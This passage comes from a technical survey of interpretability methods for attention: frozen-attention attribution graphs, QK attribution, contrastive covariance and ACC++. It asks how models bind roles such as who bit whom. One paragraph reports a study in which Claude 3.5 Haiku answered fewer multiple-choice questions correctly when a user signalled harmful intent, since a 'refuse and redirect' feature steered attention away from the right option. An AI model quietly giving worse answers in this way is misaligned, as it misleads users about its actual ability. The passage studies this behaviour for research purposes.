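| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

In Gemma 2 9B, either shift alone moves attention and the two together cancel out, as matching predicts. Gemma 3 12B shows the same pattern faintly. In the Llama models, only the keys seem to affect attention.

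That can't be a complete explanation for Llama. The keys at the boxes and objects come from tokens before the question, so they are the same whichever box the question names. If a head attends to different items for different questions, the difference has to come from the query. More likely, Llama's queries carry the binding in a form that an average difference between prompts doesn't capture. Oh and Demberg allow for this, noting that their method assumes a roughly linear code.

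### Taking an attention score apart

Lee and colleagues developed contrastive covariance, a method for finding which information in a query and a key produces a high attention score. The score is a single number, which isn't enough to identify its causes, so the method uses the full table of products $qk^\top$, which has one row for each coordinate of the query $q$ and one column for each coordinate of the key $k$.

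To isolate one piece of information, such as the order of an item in a list, they average this table over queries and keys that match on it and subtract the average over those that don't, with everything else balanced:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

For a small example, let the first coordinate of each vector encode order as $+1$ or $-1$ and the second encode the object's identity in the same way. Suppose that query and key identities agree slightly more often than not, whether or not the order matches, which gives an average product of 0.4. Then

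$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The identity information cancels, leaving the order. In a real head, this information won't line up with single coordinates, so Lee and colleagues apply a singular value decomposition to $\Delta C$. This splits $\Delta C$ into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, in order of strength. The rank is the number of pairs needed to account for 99 percent of the squared size of $\Delta C$, which is the number of dimensions in which the head compares this information.

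They first checked the method on their small trained heads, where they knew how many dimensions each hidden code had. It recovered the right numbers as long as both codes fitted into the head's 8 or 16 dimensions. When they didn't fit, the codes shared dimensions and the estimated ranks were wrong. Codes in large models may also share dimensions, so a rank measured in one is an estimate.

The main results are for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the team also applied the method to Qwen 3-4B Instruct. On 3,000 prompts about objects in lettered boxes, nine of Llama's attention heads attended to the correct box at least 30 percent of the time. For these heads, the team took queries from the last token and keys from the box letters.

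Order usually took up two or three dimensions and the object's identity nine or ten. These are small parts of the space in which a head compares queries and keys. The number of dimensions levelled off as the prompts used more objects, so the heads do not add a dimension for every new object.

Nine equally distinct tags would need eight dimensions. The order tags for a nine-item list share only two or three, so neighbouring tags must resemble each other. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that models confuse nearby tags, and may help explain why Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position works poorly in the middle of a list.

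Lee and colleagues used these subspaces to exchange order or identity between the keys of two boxes. If the columns of $V$ are the key directions for order, the change to the correct box's key is

$$\tilde{k}_{\text{correct}} = k_{\text{correct}} + VV^\top (k_{\text{other}} - k_{\text{correct}})$$

and the other box's key changes in the opposite way. The matrix $VV^\top$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the order subspace, so the two boxes trade their order information and keep the rest.

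Across 1,000 test prompts, swapping both the order and identity subspaces moved most of the attention to the wrong box, whereas swapping random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. The order test prompts asked about objects not used to find the order subspace, which rules out a memorised link to particular words. Some attention stayed on the correct box even after both swaps, so the heads also use information outside these two subspaces.

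The team intervened only on keys, but they plotted the queries too and found that query and key codes lined up, with the query for "third" near the key for "third". The plots include Llama 3.1 8B, the larger of the two Llama models whose queries seemed not to matter in Oh and Demberg's experiment. The tasks differ, since only one involves a swap, but the plots support the view that Llama's queries do carry binding information.

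The subspaces also make it possible to divide up a score. The query is a sum of its order part, its identity part and a remainder, and the score is linear in the query, so

$$s_i = s_i^{\text{order}} + s_i^{\text{identity}} + s_i^{\text{rest}}$$

for every box $i$. With invented numbers, a score of 6 for the correct box might consist of 1.5 from order, 3.5 from identity and 1 that neither explains. In the example that Lee and colleagues show, identity contributes more than order, though this may only reflect its larger number of dimensions. The division also brings out mistakes that the final weights hide: the order part gives some credit to one wrong box and the identity part to another. Where the subspaces overlap, the shares depend on which of them the researcher removes first.

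This gives a list of reasons why a head attended where it did, which frozen graphs lack. QK attribution makes a similar split using dictionary features. Contrastive covariance needs no dictionary, but the researcher has to know in advance what to look for, and the result depends on how they define a match.

For agents and patients, the first average would cover the keys of the one bitten, and the second the keys of the biter, across the four active and passive sentences about the dog and the man. Each noun and each position fills each role equally often, so neither identity nor word order alone could produce the difference. The method would even detect the head from the earlier example whose query carries only the voice and whose key carries only the position, because $\Delta C$ would equal 2.

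### What a frozen graph could show

| Study | Where the binding sits | What a frozen graph could show |
|---|---|---|
| Denning and colleagues | attention weights of some BERT heads, weakly in hidden units | what the heads copy |
| Aljaafari and colleagues | whole heads and MLPs | unclear, since nodes don't separate attending from copying |
| Feng and Steinhardt | vectors added to the residual stream | the tags, if the transcoder has features for them |
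| Dai and colleagues | residual-stream subspace of two to five dimensions | the indices, if the transcoder has features for them |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | pointers in the residual stream of the last token | the pointers arriving there |
| Prakash and colleagues | order tags in the residual stream, which queries and keys compare | tags and answers as heads copy them |
| Oh and Demberg | queries and keys in Gemma, most visibly keys in Llama | the answer as heads copy it |
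| Lee and colleagues | low-dimensional subspaces of queries and keys | what the heads copy |

A frozen graph handles copying well. It could trace the answer "coffee" back to the word "coffee", or "sock" to the first mention of the sock. If the transcoder has features for order tags, the graph could also follow a tag from a character's name to the drink, because the tag travels through an OV circuit. It would not explain the comparison between a pointer and an address, which determines the drink or box the model retrieves.

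Pruning can remove a binding from a frozen graph even when the model keeps that binding in its residual stream. Suppose a transcoder had a feature for "second drink", active at the last token of the story about Carla. Its main effect would be on where the heads in layers 52 to 56 attend, and a frozen graph has no edge for that effect. Unless the feature also affects the answer by another route, pruning would remove it. Pruning would then remove the order tags at "coffee" and the tags at Carla's name, because they influence the answer through this feature. The finished graph would show "coffee" in the story leading to "coffee" in the answer, but not the binding, which the model had represented in its residual stream for more than 30 layers.

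## What have published graphs shown where attention decides the answer?

Several published attribution graphs trace an answer back to a word in the prompt without showing why the model chose that word. Ameisen and colleagues present two such graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku as examples of their method failing, along with a less certain case from the 18-layer model.

### Three graphs that leave out the choice

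The clearest failure involves the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". In the graph, features for the word "Sally" have direct edges to the output and to features that promote saying "Sally", but the graph doesn't show what produces those edges.

Researchers had already explained this behaviour in much smaller transformers, with two attention layers and no MLPs. These models use an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came next. A head in the first layer records at the position of "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt". When the model reaches the second "Aunt", the induction head's query matches that information, so the head attends to "Sally" and copies it. The information about "Aunt" acts only through the key, and freezing attention removes that kind of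 effect. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might be a step back from the older methods on this prompt.

The text contains only one name, so the model doesn't have to choose between names. If it also mentioned an Uncle Bob, an induction head might use the title to choose between the two. The graph would then trace the answer to the right name but wouldn't show the title's role in the choice.

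Another graph concerns a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", which is active on the correct option, but it does not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct.

This graph does recover one link, between the letter and its option. A feature at "1945" carries the information that "(b)" came before it, and frozen attention preserves what heads copy from there. The graph doesn't explain why the model read from "1945" and not from "1776". Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found three features that seem to fire on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Their interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They believe that the choice depends on attention patterns but describe their account of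 the mechanism as largely conjecture.

The graph also has a path straight from the letter "B" to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that here the model may give "B" and "1945" the same binding ID and use it to attend directly to the letter. If so, even the link between letter and option would act through attention, and the graph would not show it.

The evidence about "National" is weaker. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word has almost no influence in the acronym graph because it acts through attention, but a word that did nothing would look the same in the graph. A simple way to check would be to replace "National" with a word that has a different initial and let the attention patterns change.

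### Which prompts researchers chose

Ameisen and colleagues found their graphs "essentially useless" in some cases where attention was central to the answer, and they suspect it is central on a wide variety of prompts. They chose case studies in which it was not central, which is a reasonable way to demonstrate a new method. But they don't give a failure rate, and the published successes don't show how often a graph would explain an ordinary answer.

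None of the 16 hand-written prompts they list requires the model to work out who did what to whom. The closest in form is "grass: green sky: blue corn: yellow carrot: orange strawberry:", which the model completes with "red". The prompt pairs things with colours, but "strawberry" appears only at the end, so the model can't look up its colour in an earlier pair and has to rely on what it learned in training.

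Goodfire, an interpretability company, chose its test in a similar way in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. It trained a CLT on GPT-2 small and computed a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a year after 1711. It chose this task because earlier work had traced the computation mostly to MLPs, which CLTs are designed to analyse. The graph contained sensible features, including some that respond to the larger numbers in a sequence.

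Goodfire's follow-up also shows that a single prompt can reveal little about a feature. The researchers fed the model about 100 versions of the sentence with different starting years. The feature that contributed most to the answer "18" promoted later years and suppressed those up to about 12, which looks right for a war that began in 1711. But it did much the same for other starting years, and could promote "62" after a war that began in 1790. The graph of the original prompt could not have shown this. A feature that seems to represent "the one bitten" in a single sentence should likewise be tested on sentences that vary the voice and the order of the nouns.

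### Would the checks catch a missing binding?

If a graph omits a binding, an experiment on the model could expose the omission by contradicting the graph. This depends mainly on whether attention patterns can change during the experiment.

Two later sources add to the experiments in the original paper. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that computes attribution graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters and lets users intervene on the features. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group a graph's features automatically and test the groups by swapping one entity for another.

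| Experiment | Attention patterns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues: run the replacement model with every MLP replaced | free | same top prediction as the original on 50% of the test prompts |
| Ameisen and colleagues: remove a feature and measure the change in the output | fixed | influence in the graph predicts the effect better than direct edges or activation |
| Ameisen and colleagues: remove a feature and measure the change in later features | fixed | rank correlation of 0.72 |
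| Ameisen and colleagues: disturb the original and local replacement models in the same way | fixed in both | cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later |
| Hanna and colleagues: suppress "Texas" features and boost "California" features | not stated | top answer changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento" |
| Birardi and Paulo: exchange one entity for another | free | the new answer appears in 19 to 78% of pairs, depending on the topic |

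A little algebra shows why fixed attention matters. Let $A_j$ be the weight that a head gives to position $j$, and let $v_j$ be what it would add to some later quantity, such as a logit, if all its attention were on that position. The head then adds $h = \sum_j A_j v_j$. If an intervention changes the weights by $\Delta A_j$ and the content by $\Delta v_j$, the total change is

$$\Delta h = \sum_j A_j\,\Delta v_j + \sum_j \Delta A_j\, v_j + \sum_j \Delta A_j\,\Delta v_j$$

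An attribution graph predicts only the first sum. An experiment with fixed attention sets every $\Delta A_j$ to zero, so it also measures only the first sum. The two can therefore agree perfectly even if the other sums would be large when attention is free to change. In the worked example with the dog and the man, removing the "noun after the verb" feature lowers the logit of "man" from 9.82 to 5, and the whole drop comes from the second sum.

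A missing binding can't lower the correlation of 0.72 and might even raise it. A feature that works only by directing attention has almost no influence in the graph and, with attention fixed, almost no measured effect when researchers remove it, so the comparison counts it as a correct prediction.

The comparison also ignores signs, since influence in these graphs is unsigned. The sign matters in a choice between two nouns because a feature that raises "man" and one that lowers it support opposite answers about who was bitten.

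The cosine similarity of about 0.8 also excludes changes in attention patterns, so the remaining disagreement must have other causes. At the same layer, the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that errors in the size of the changes come largely from the local replacement model's fixed normalization. If attention were free to change in the original model, any effect on attention patterns would add to the disagreement.

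Although the full replacement model computes its own attention patterns, running it does not test whether an attribution graph recovers role bindings. If the cross-layer transcoder fails to reproduce a role code that an MLP writes and a later head needs, the head may attend to the wrong noun and the replacement model may give the wrong answer. But if the code passes directly from one attention head to another, the replacement model could answer correctly while its graph left out the roles.

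Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that graphs from their library often miss features relevant to attention. The library offers three kinds of intervention. The default recomputes the MLP features between the change and the output, so a change can have knock-on effects, while the other two block some or all of these effects. Hanna and colleagues don't say whether attention patterns stay fixed during any of the three, so users would need to check this before treating a result as a test of binding.

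In one demonstration, Hanna and colleagues had Gemma-2 (2B), a small open model from Google, name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They multiplied the activations of the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original values. The top answer changed from "Austin" (probability 0.44) to "Sacramento" (0.30). This is good evidence that the features represent the state and affect the answer. But the prompt mentions only one city, so the model never has to work out which of two cities the question is about.

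Hanna and Ameisen studied features for words that a model is about to write, such as an "accountant" feature that leads it to write "an" instead of "a". Boosting these features helped the models choose the right article. The effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze the model's other features, so much of the influence had passed through those features. Repeating the intervention with attention patterns frozen instead would show how much of the influence depends on changes in attention.

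### Swapping one entity for another

Birardi and Paulo provide the largest published set of swaps, with 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B. They first run each feature of a graph on a few short prompts about the concepts involved. A feature that keeps peaking on the word "Texas" gets the label "Texas", and one that peaks just before "Austin" gets "Say (Austin)". Features with the same label and type of behaviour form a supernode.

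To swap one prompt's entity for another's, they suppress the features for the original entity and amplify those for the new one. With US states, for example, they can target the city, the state, the capital or any combination. They count a swap as successful if the model's continuation contains the first token of the new answer. As a control, they intervene on the same number of randomly chosen features in the same layers.

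| Question | Pairs | Labelled features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These rates are generous because they use the best combination of features for each pair and, where the default strength failed, a search for a better one. The random control had a similar search, so the gap between the columns is still informative. The automatic labels also worked about as well as human ones. When the new answer was always Austin, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of the other 49 states, and groups based on a person's labels for the Dallas graph succeeded for 38.

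Attention patterns were free to change throughout, and Birardi and Paulo rightly regard this as a stronger test than one with fixed attention, where the design guarantees some of the effects. Still, some successes are weak evidence of how the model finds an answer, because amplifying features that promote "Austin" can make it output "Austin" without affecting any earlier step.

The swaps also don't test role binding. Each question is about one entity, and the intervention replaces it with another, so the concepts themselves change. Both sentences of a role-swapped pair would give supernodes called "dog" and "man", so suppressing one prompt's entities and amplifying the other's would target the same labels. The method would need separate labels for "man as biter" and "man as bitten", but its naming rules use only words.

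Another obstacle is that Birardi and Paulo select features from a graph computed with frozen attention, keeping those with the most influence on the output. For the Dallas prompt, this left 1,182 features, 458 of which ended up in the eight supernodes. This selection probably dropped any feature that mattered only because it directed attention, and the interventions can't reveal a dropped feature's effect even when attention is free to change.

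### How much direct evidence exists?

Indirect object identification is a standard test of how models track people in a sentence. The model has to name a recipient, as in Munigety's prompts about Mary and John. A literature search found no attribution graphs of this task. Munigety's features came from a sparse autoencoder at one layer, so they don't provide one.

Such a graph would be useful, but it would not settle the question of role binding, because a model can solve this task by counting names. Counting would not distinguish the prompts in a true role-swapped pair, because both contain the same words the same number of times.

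No direct test of frozen-attention graphs on true role-swapped sentences has turned up, so there is no known evidence that these graphs recover agents and patients, and no known measured failure on such a pair. The expectation that they would often fail rests on how the graphs work and on failures like "Aunt Sally".

The nearest example in the circuit-tracer paper is Hanna and colleagues' graph for a sentence that begins "The keys on the cabinet", where the verb has to agree with "keys" and not "cabinet". One feature in the graph seems to fire at the end of plural subjects. A feature like this can carry grammatical information that a graph with frozen attention could include, but it represents whether the subject is plural, not which noun did something to the other. Further sentences, such as "The cabinet with the keys", would also be needed to show that the feature follows the subject and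 not just the first noun.

Gemma-2-2B would be convenient for a direct test because it already has public CLTs. Researchers could compute unpruned graphs for the four active and passive sentences about the dog and the man, each followed by a question asking who was bitten. They could then look for features that vary with a noun's role or position, swap them between the two nouns at their ordinary strengths, and run the model both with attention free to change and with it frozen.

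If the answer changed only with attention free, the exchanged features would be directing attention, and the frozen graph would have missed their effect. If the answer also changed with attention fixed, the graph could represent at least part of the binding. If it changed in neither case, the researchers might have picked the wrong features, or the model might have other ways to find the answer.

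## Does splitting attention scores into feature pairs bring the roles back?

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues published a method for explaining the attention patterns that attribution graphs had taken as given. Its first part, QK attribution, splits a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. Its second part, head loadings, measures how much of each graph edge passed through each head, which shows researchers which heads' scores to split.

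### From one score to a list of feature pairs

A head's attention score is bilinear. If the key side stays fixed, the score is linear in the query-side residual stream, and if the query side stays fixed, it is linear in the key-side one. So if both residual streams are sums, the score is a sum of products. Kamath and colleagues train SAEs on the residual stream, which turns each stream into a sum of features, a constant bias $b$, and an error $\varepsilon$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct:

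$$x_i = \sum_m a_m v_m + b + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_n a'_n v_n + b + \varepsilon_j$$

Writing $W_{QK}$ for $W_Q^\top W_K$ and multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n a_m a'_n\; v_m^\top W_{QK}\, v_n \;+\; (\text{terms with } b) \;+\; (\text{terms with } \varepsilon)$$

These terms add up to the score once the researcher replaces any normalization step with a linear approximation. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the labels of the features in the largest ones. Some bias terms pair a key-side feature with the query's bias, so they raise the score regardless of which features are active at the query position.

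*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) separates each feature-pair term into two factors. The product of activations $a_m a'_n$ depends on the prompt, while $v_m^\top W_{QK} v_n$ depends only on the model's weights, so researchers can compute it even for features that were not active on the prompt.

In the dog-and-man example, the head gave "man" a score of 4 after "The dog bit the man". QK attribution assigns the whole score to one feature pair, with "asks for the one bitten, active clause" on the query side and "noun after the verb" on the key side. This pair explains why the head attends to "man", which the frozen graph left out. It also correctly predicts the effect of swapping the two position features. The pair then occurs at "dog", so "dog" gets the score of 4 and 0.982 of the attention.

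One active sentence is still not enough to distinguish the role head from the position head, because both give 4 to this pair, but the passive sentences are. The table lists the weight factor for each pair, with all activations equal to 1.

| Query feature | Key feature | Role head | Position head |
|---|---|---|---|
| one bitten, active clause | noun after the verb | 4 | 4 |
| one bitten, active clause | noun before the verb | 0 | 0 |
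| one bitten, passive clause | noun after the verb | 0 | 4 |
| one bitten, passive clause | noun before the verb | 4 | 0 |

After "The man was bitten by the dog", the role head's score of 4 goes to "man", and QK attribution traces it to the feature pair in the last row. The position head's score goes to "dog" and comes from the pair in the third row. Because the weight factor doesn't depend on the prompt, a researcher who knew which features to look up could fill in this table without running the passive sentences.

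The model reads left to right, so the key-side features at "man" are the same in "The man bit the dog" and "The man was bitten by the dog". If a head attends directly to the first noun when that noun is the one bitten, but not when it is the biter, the difference has to come from the query side. At the second noun, a key-side feature could carry the role itself because the model has already read the verb. A researcher who looks only for a feature like "the one bitten" on the nouns could miss half the cases.

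### Which heads carried the edge

Splitting an attention score is useful only if the researcher has picked the right head, which is hard in a transcoder graph because each edge sums every route between two features. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information crossing ten layers can, at each layer, pass through one head or skip them all. That gives $13^{10}$ routes, about 138 billion, without counting the different words a route could pass through. The count grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features, and cross-layer transcoders don't prevent this.

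Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing features at every layer, so that no edge spans more than one layer of heads. They considered two other methods. One replaced the attention layers with a type of transcoder, and the other trained SAEs on each attention layer's output. In both, errors built up in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions, so they chose SAEs on the residual stream.

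An edge between features in adjacent layers then has three parts, one through attention, one through the MLP and one straight along the residual stream. The attention part is a sum over the heads of that layer, and each head's term is its head loading:

$$L_h = a_s\, a_t\; \left(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\right) A^h_{ij}$$

Here $s$ is the source feature at position $j$, $t$ is the target feature at position $i$, and $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their decoder vectors. Suppose two heads carry "man" to a "say man" feature, and both features have activation 1. The first head has an attention weight of 0.98 and an OV effect of 10, so its loading is 9.8. The second has a weight of 0.5 and an effect of 2, so its loading is 1. The first head carries about 91 percent of this attention-mediated effect, so its attention score is the one to explain.

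This choice gives an account of attention but loses some of the clarity about MLPs that made transcoders attractive. In a transcoder graph, the MLPs are sums of features, and the effect of one feature on another is linear. In the new graphs, information passes from one layer's features to the next through the model's original MLP, whose response to one feature depends on everything else at that position. Kamath and colleagues use gradients for this step, and they warn that the results could be uninterpretable or valid only for the particular prompt.

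### Aunt Sally, opposites and the right option

The frozen graph for "Aunt Sally" traced the answer to the earlier "Sally" without explaining how the model found it. Kamath and colleagues looked up the heads with high loadings on the edge from that "Sally" and split their attention scores into feature pairs. The heads combined two heuristics, attending to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

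To test this, they reduced the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only inside the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings. This changed where those heads attend, which is the effect that frozen attention leaves out, without changing what the heads would copy from "Sally". Haiku then predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally".

They also traced how "Sally" came to carry information about "Aunt". A different set of heads attends from "Sally" to the word before it, because "first name" features on the query side match "title preceding name" features on the key side. These heads turn an "Aunt" feature into a "last token was Aunt" feature at "Sally". Their output then becomes part of another head's key, and freezing attention patterns drops this kind of combination.

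The "aunt/uncle" label is a little worrying for role binding. If the text also mentioned an Uncle Bob, a feature for names of aunts and uncles would presumably be active on both names, and this pair alone could not explain why the model chose Sally. A more specific match would have to distinguish the two names. Kamath and colleagues found one in a related prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", which ends with "Aunt Mary" for Haiku to complete with "Sue". A "Mary" feature on the query side matched "token after 'Mary'" on the key side, and the two "name of aunt/uncle" features also matched each other. "Mary" did not interact strongly with "name of aunt/uncle". The head adds up separate matches, much as order and object identity contributed separately in Lee and colleagues' study of Llama.

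Earlier heads can write features onto a word that aren't apparent from the text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. According to QK attribution, the strongest pair matched an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written Zambian features at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08. A feature such as "the one bitten" at a noun could direct attention in the same way, and QK attribution could find it.

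In a third prompt, Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand" ("big"), and a few heads carry the edges from "small" to "large". Suppressing "opposite" features on the query side made the model predict French synonyms of "small" instead. Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports consistent results in a different model, although there the "opposite" features acted mostly through the keys.

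For the question about the end of World War II, the main pair combined a query-side feature that represents being about to answer a multiple-choice question with a key-side "correct answer" feature. The "correct answer" feature also interacted with the query's bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the model has to pick an option. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the feature on option B, and in two cases also adding it to option A or C. They report that the tests validated the mechanism. How the model computes the "correct answer" feature remains unclear because error nodes obscure its inputs from other words.

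Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) include a larger test of the same heads, on 129 two-option questions. Haiku answered all of them correctly, but only 48.1 percent when a preceding statement suggested that the user would do harm with the answer. Under the harmful statements, a "refuse and redirect" feature on the query side interacted negatively with "harm detection" features on the key side. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs in the same head. Suppressing "refuse and redirect" restored accuracy to 93 percent, even when the suppression applied only to the query side of some middle-layer heads. So a head can attend to the wrong option because a feature pair pushes attention away from the right one.

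Other evidence suggests that the "correct answer" feature can't fully explain how models answer multiple-choice questions. *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* tested Llama 3 models on prompts that list the options before the question. A model can't mark the correct option as it processes the list, because the question hasn't appeared yet. Some models still answered more than 90 percent of these prompts correctly, and they relied on nearly the same heads as when the question came first. The analysis covers only the heads' direct effects on the answer, so the same heads could be using different features in the two orders. But passives pose a similar problem, since a model can't mark the first noun as the one bitten before it has processed the verb.

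### The yellow banana and the red banana

In another of Kamath and colleagues' prompts, the user asks for a yes or no answer to "The color of a banana is yellow?" Haiku answers "Yes", or "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls that bananas are yellow and then compares that with the colour in the question.

Traced backwards, "Yes" came from "correct answer" features, which received input from a feature for plausible properties of things. "No" came from features for false statements about equalities, which received input from a "discordant statements" feature. In both prompts, the next step back was a mix of general noun features and some banana features at the word "banana". The mix differed somewhat between the two prompts, but nothing in it explained why "banana" led to "plausible" in one case and "discordant" in the other.

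The difference was that the edges passed through what the team calls concordance heads in the yellow prompt and discordance heads in the red prompt. QK attribution showed that both sets compare a colour feature on the query side with banana features on the key side, but respond in opposite ways. The same heads behaved similarly on sums, where Haiku had to say whether 18+5 or 18+6 is 23.

| Query side | Key side | Concordance heads' score | Discordance heads' score |
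|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | "banana" | raised | lowered |
| "red" | "banana" | lowered | raised |
| "numbers separated by an interval of 5" | "5" | raised | lowered |
| "numbers separated by an interval of 5" | "6" | lowered | raised |

To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues took the yellow prompt and changed only the query-side input of these heads, adding one "red" feature and suppressing one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads attended less from "yellow" to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed to "No". The intervention worked even at moderate strengths. Scaling the output of a single head of either kind also changed the answer, but changing "No" to "Yes" through a concordance head took stronger scaling than changing "Yes" to "No" through a discordance head. The researchers suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different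 aspect of a statement, which would mean a statement has to pass more checks to be judged correct than it has to fail to be judged wrong.

This is the closest published parallel to a role swap, where only the relation between the participants changes. The inputs at "banana" were similar in both prompts, and the relation between the colour and the fruit determined which heads carried them. A frozen graph sums over the heads, so it shows that "banana" leads to different features but not why. Head loadings show which heads carried the inputs, and QK attribution shows why those heads did. A similar analysis could work for agents and patients. In the code $Ax + By$, the head that carries a noun determines its role. Head loadings would show which head carried "man", and QK attribution would show whether the verb's voice affected that.

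The parallel is incomplete, though. "Yellow" and "red" are different words, so the two prompts don't contain the same concepts. Haiku also learned the colour of bananas in training, but it can't know from training which of two people bit the other in a new sentence. And the banana heads detect whether two things fit together, a relation that has no direction. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same concepts, so a head that only checked whether they fit could respond the same way to both.

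Kamath and colleagues list entity binding among the topics they want to study next. No published study appears to have applied QK attribution to it since, or to agents and patients. Oh and Demberg came close by shifting binding IDs in queries and keys, as did Lee and colleagues by separating order from identity in a head's scores. But both estimated their directions by averaging over prompts designed for the purpose, without a dictionary of features. Kamath and colleagues also cite earlier work on indirect object identification that computed QK attributions for some heads, taken from a previous manual analysis, and analysed them alongside transcoder-based attribution graphs.

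### Softmax, and a circuit that changes with word order

QK attribution splits an attention score into contributions from feature pairs, but attention depends on how that score compares with the scores at other positions. Suppose "man" scores 4, with 3 from a pair that any noun would satisfy and 1 from a pair that depends on its role, while "dog" scores only the 3 from the general noun pair. That pair contributes most to the score for "man", but it doesn't affect the choice between the nouns because it raises both scores equally. The role pair alone moves the attention on "man" from 0.5 to 0.73. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their method gives the terms at every position, including negative ones, but researchers have to find the important competition by hand.

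Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, include the competition in the calculation. Their method, ACC++, works on the original model and needs no SAEs or transcoders. It explains one attention weight at a time:

1. It writes the residual stream as a sum of what each earlier component (the embeddings, heads and MLPs) wrote there.
2. It applies a singular value decomposition to the head's QK matrix. Each combination of a component and one of the resulting directions is a candidate "signal".
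3. It estimates how much each signal contributed to the attention weight after softmax.
4. It removes the signals with the largest contributions, one by one, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation.

The third step uses integrated gradients, averaging along a path from all scores at zero to the actual scores. If signal $k$ contributes $C_{kj}$ to the score of position $j$, its share of the weight on position $s$ is

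$$IG_k = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\left(C_{ks} - \sum_j C_{kj}\, p_j(t)\right) dt$$

where $p_j(t)$ is the attention on position $j$ at point $t$ on the path. A signal that adds the same amount to every position has a bracket of zero and gets no credit. With the invented numbers above, the general noun signal gets 0 and the role signal gets 0.23, the whole increase from 0.5 to 0.73.

The threshold is $k/d$, where $d$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to and $k$ is between 1.5 and 2.5. The prompt "The dog bit the man. The one who was bitten was the" has 13 words and punctuation marks. If each is one token, and "man" has a score of 4 while the other 12 have a score of 0, "man" gets 0.82 of the attention. Removing the signal behind that score leaves 0.08, which is below the threshold of 0.19 for $k = 2.5$. ACC++ then repeats the procedure for the heads that wrote the signal to build a circuit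 for the prompt.

Franco and colleagues applied the method to indirect object identification with 3,000 prompts, built from 15 wordings and two orders of the names. The prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" names the giver first, and the other order names the recipient first. The correct answer is the recipient in both orders. They traced circuits for the prompts that the model answered correctly and grouped the circuits by similarity.

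In GPT-2 small, the circuits divided cleanly by the order of the names. Both groups shared much of their machinery, including a head in layer 9 that copies the recipient's name to the output, but the signals reaching that head differed greatly. When the giver came first, four earlier heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair, and the layer 9 head used this mark to locate her name. When the recipient came first, that mark would have pointed to the wrong person, and the head relied on vaguer cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions after reading examples of each signal, so they are suggestive at best.

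Other models behaved differently. In Pythia-160M the circuits grouped by wording, and in Gemma-2 2B neither order nor wording separated them cleanly.

Changing the order of the names is like changing an active sentence to a passive one, because the roles stay the same. GPT-2 answered correctly in both orders, but how it marked the recipient depended on position, so an explanation based on one order would have been wrong for the other.

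*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) presents a related method, UNPACK, that also runs on the original model. It passes credit backwards from the answer through the heads and MLPs to the words of the prompt. On GPT-2 small, it ranked the recipient as the most important token in 97 of 100 prompts. It also recovered the three known connections between heads in this circuit, including whether each ran through a query, a key or a value.

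UNPACK also needs a rule for sharing credit between the query and the key. The simplest version treats the query as fixed context and gives the key all the credit for the attention. In the dog-and-man example, "noun after the verb" would get the credit and the voice of the clause would get none. Other versions give the query, key and value a third each, which is only a convention. QK attribution avoids the choice by listing each query-key feature pair as a unit, which suits role binding better because the role depends on both voice and position.

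### Positions, scattered pairs and errors

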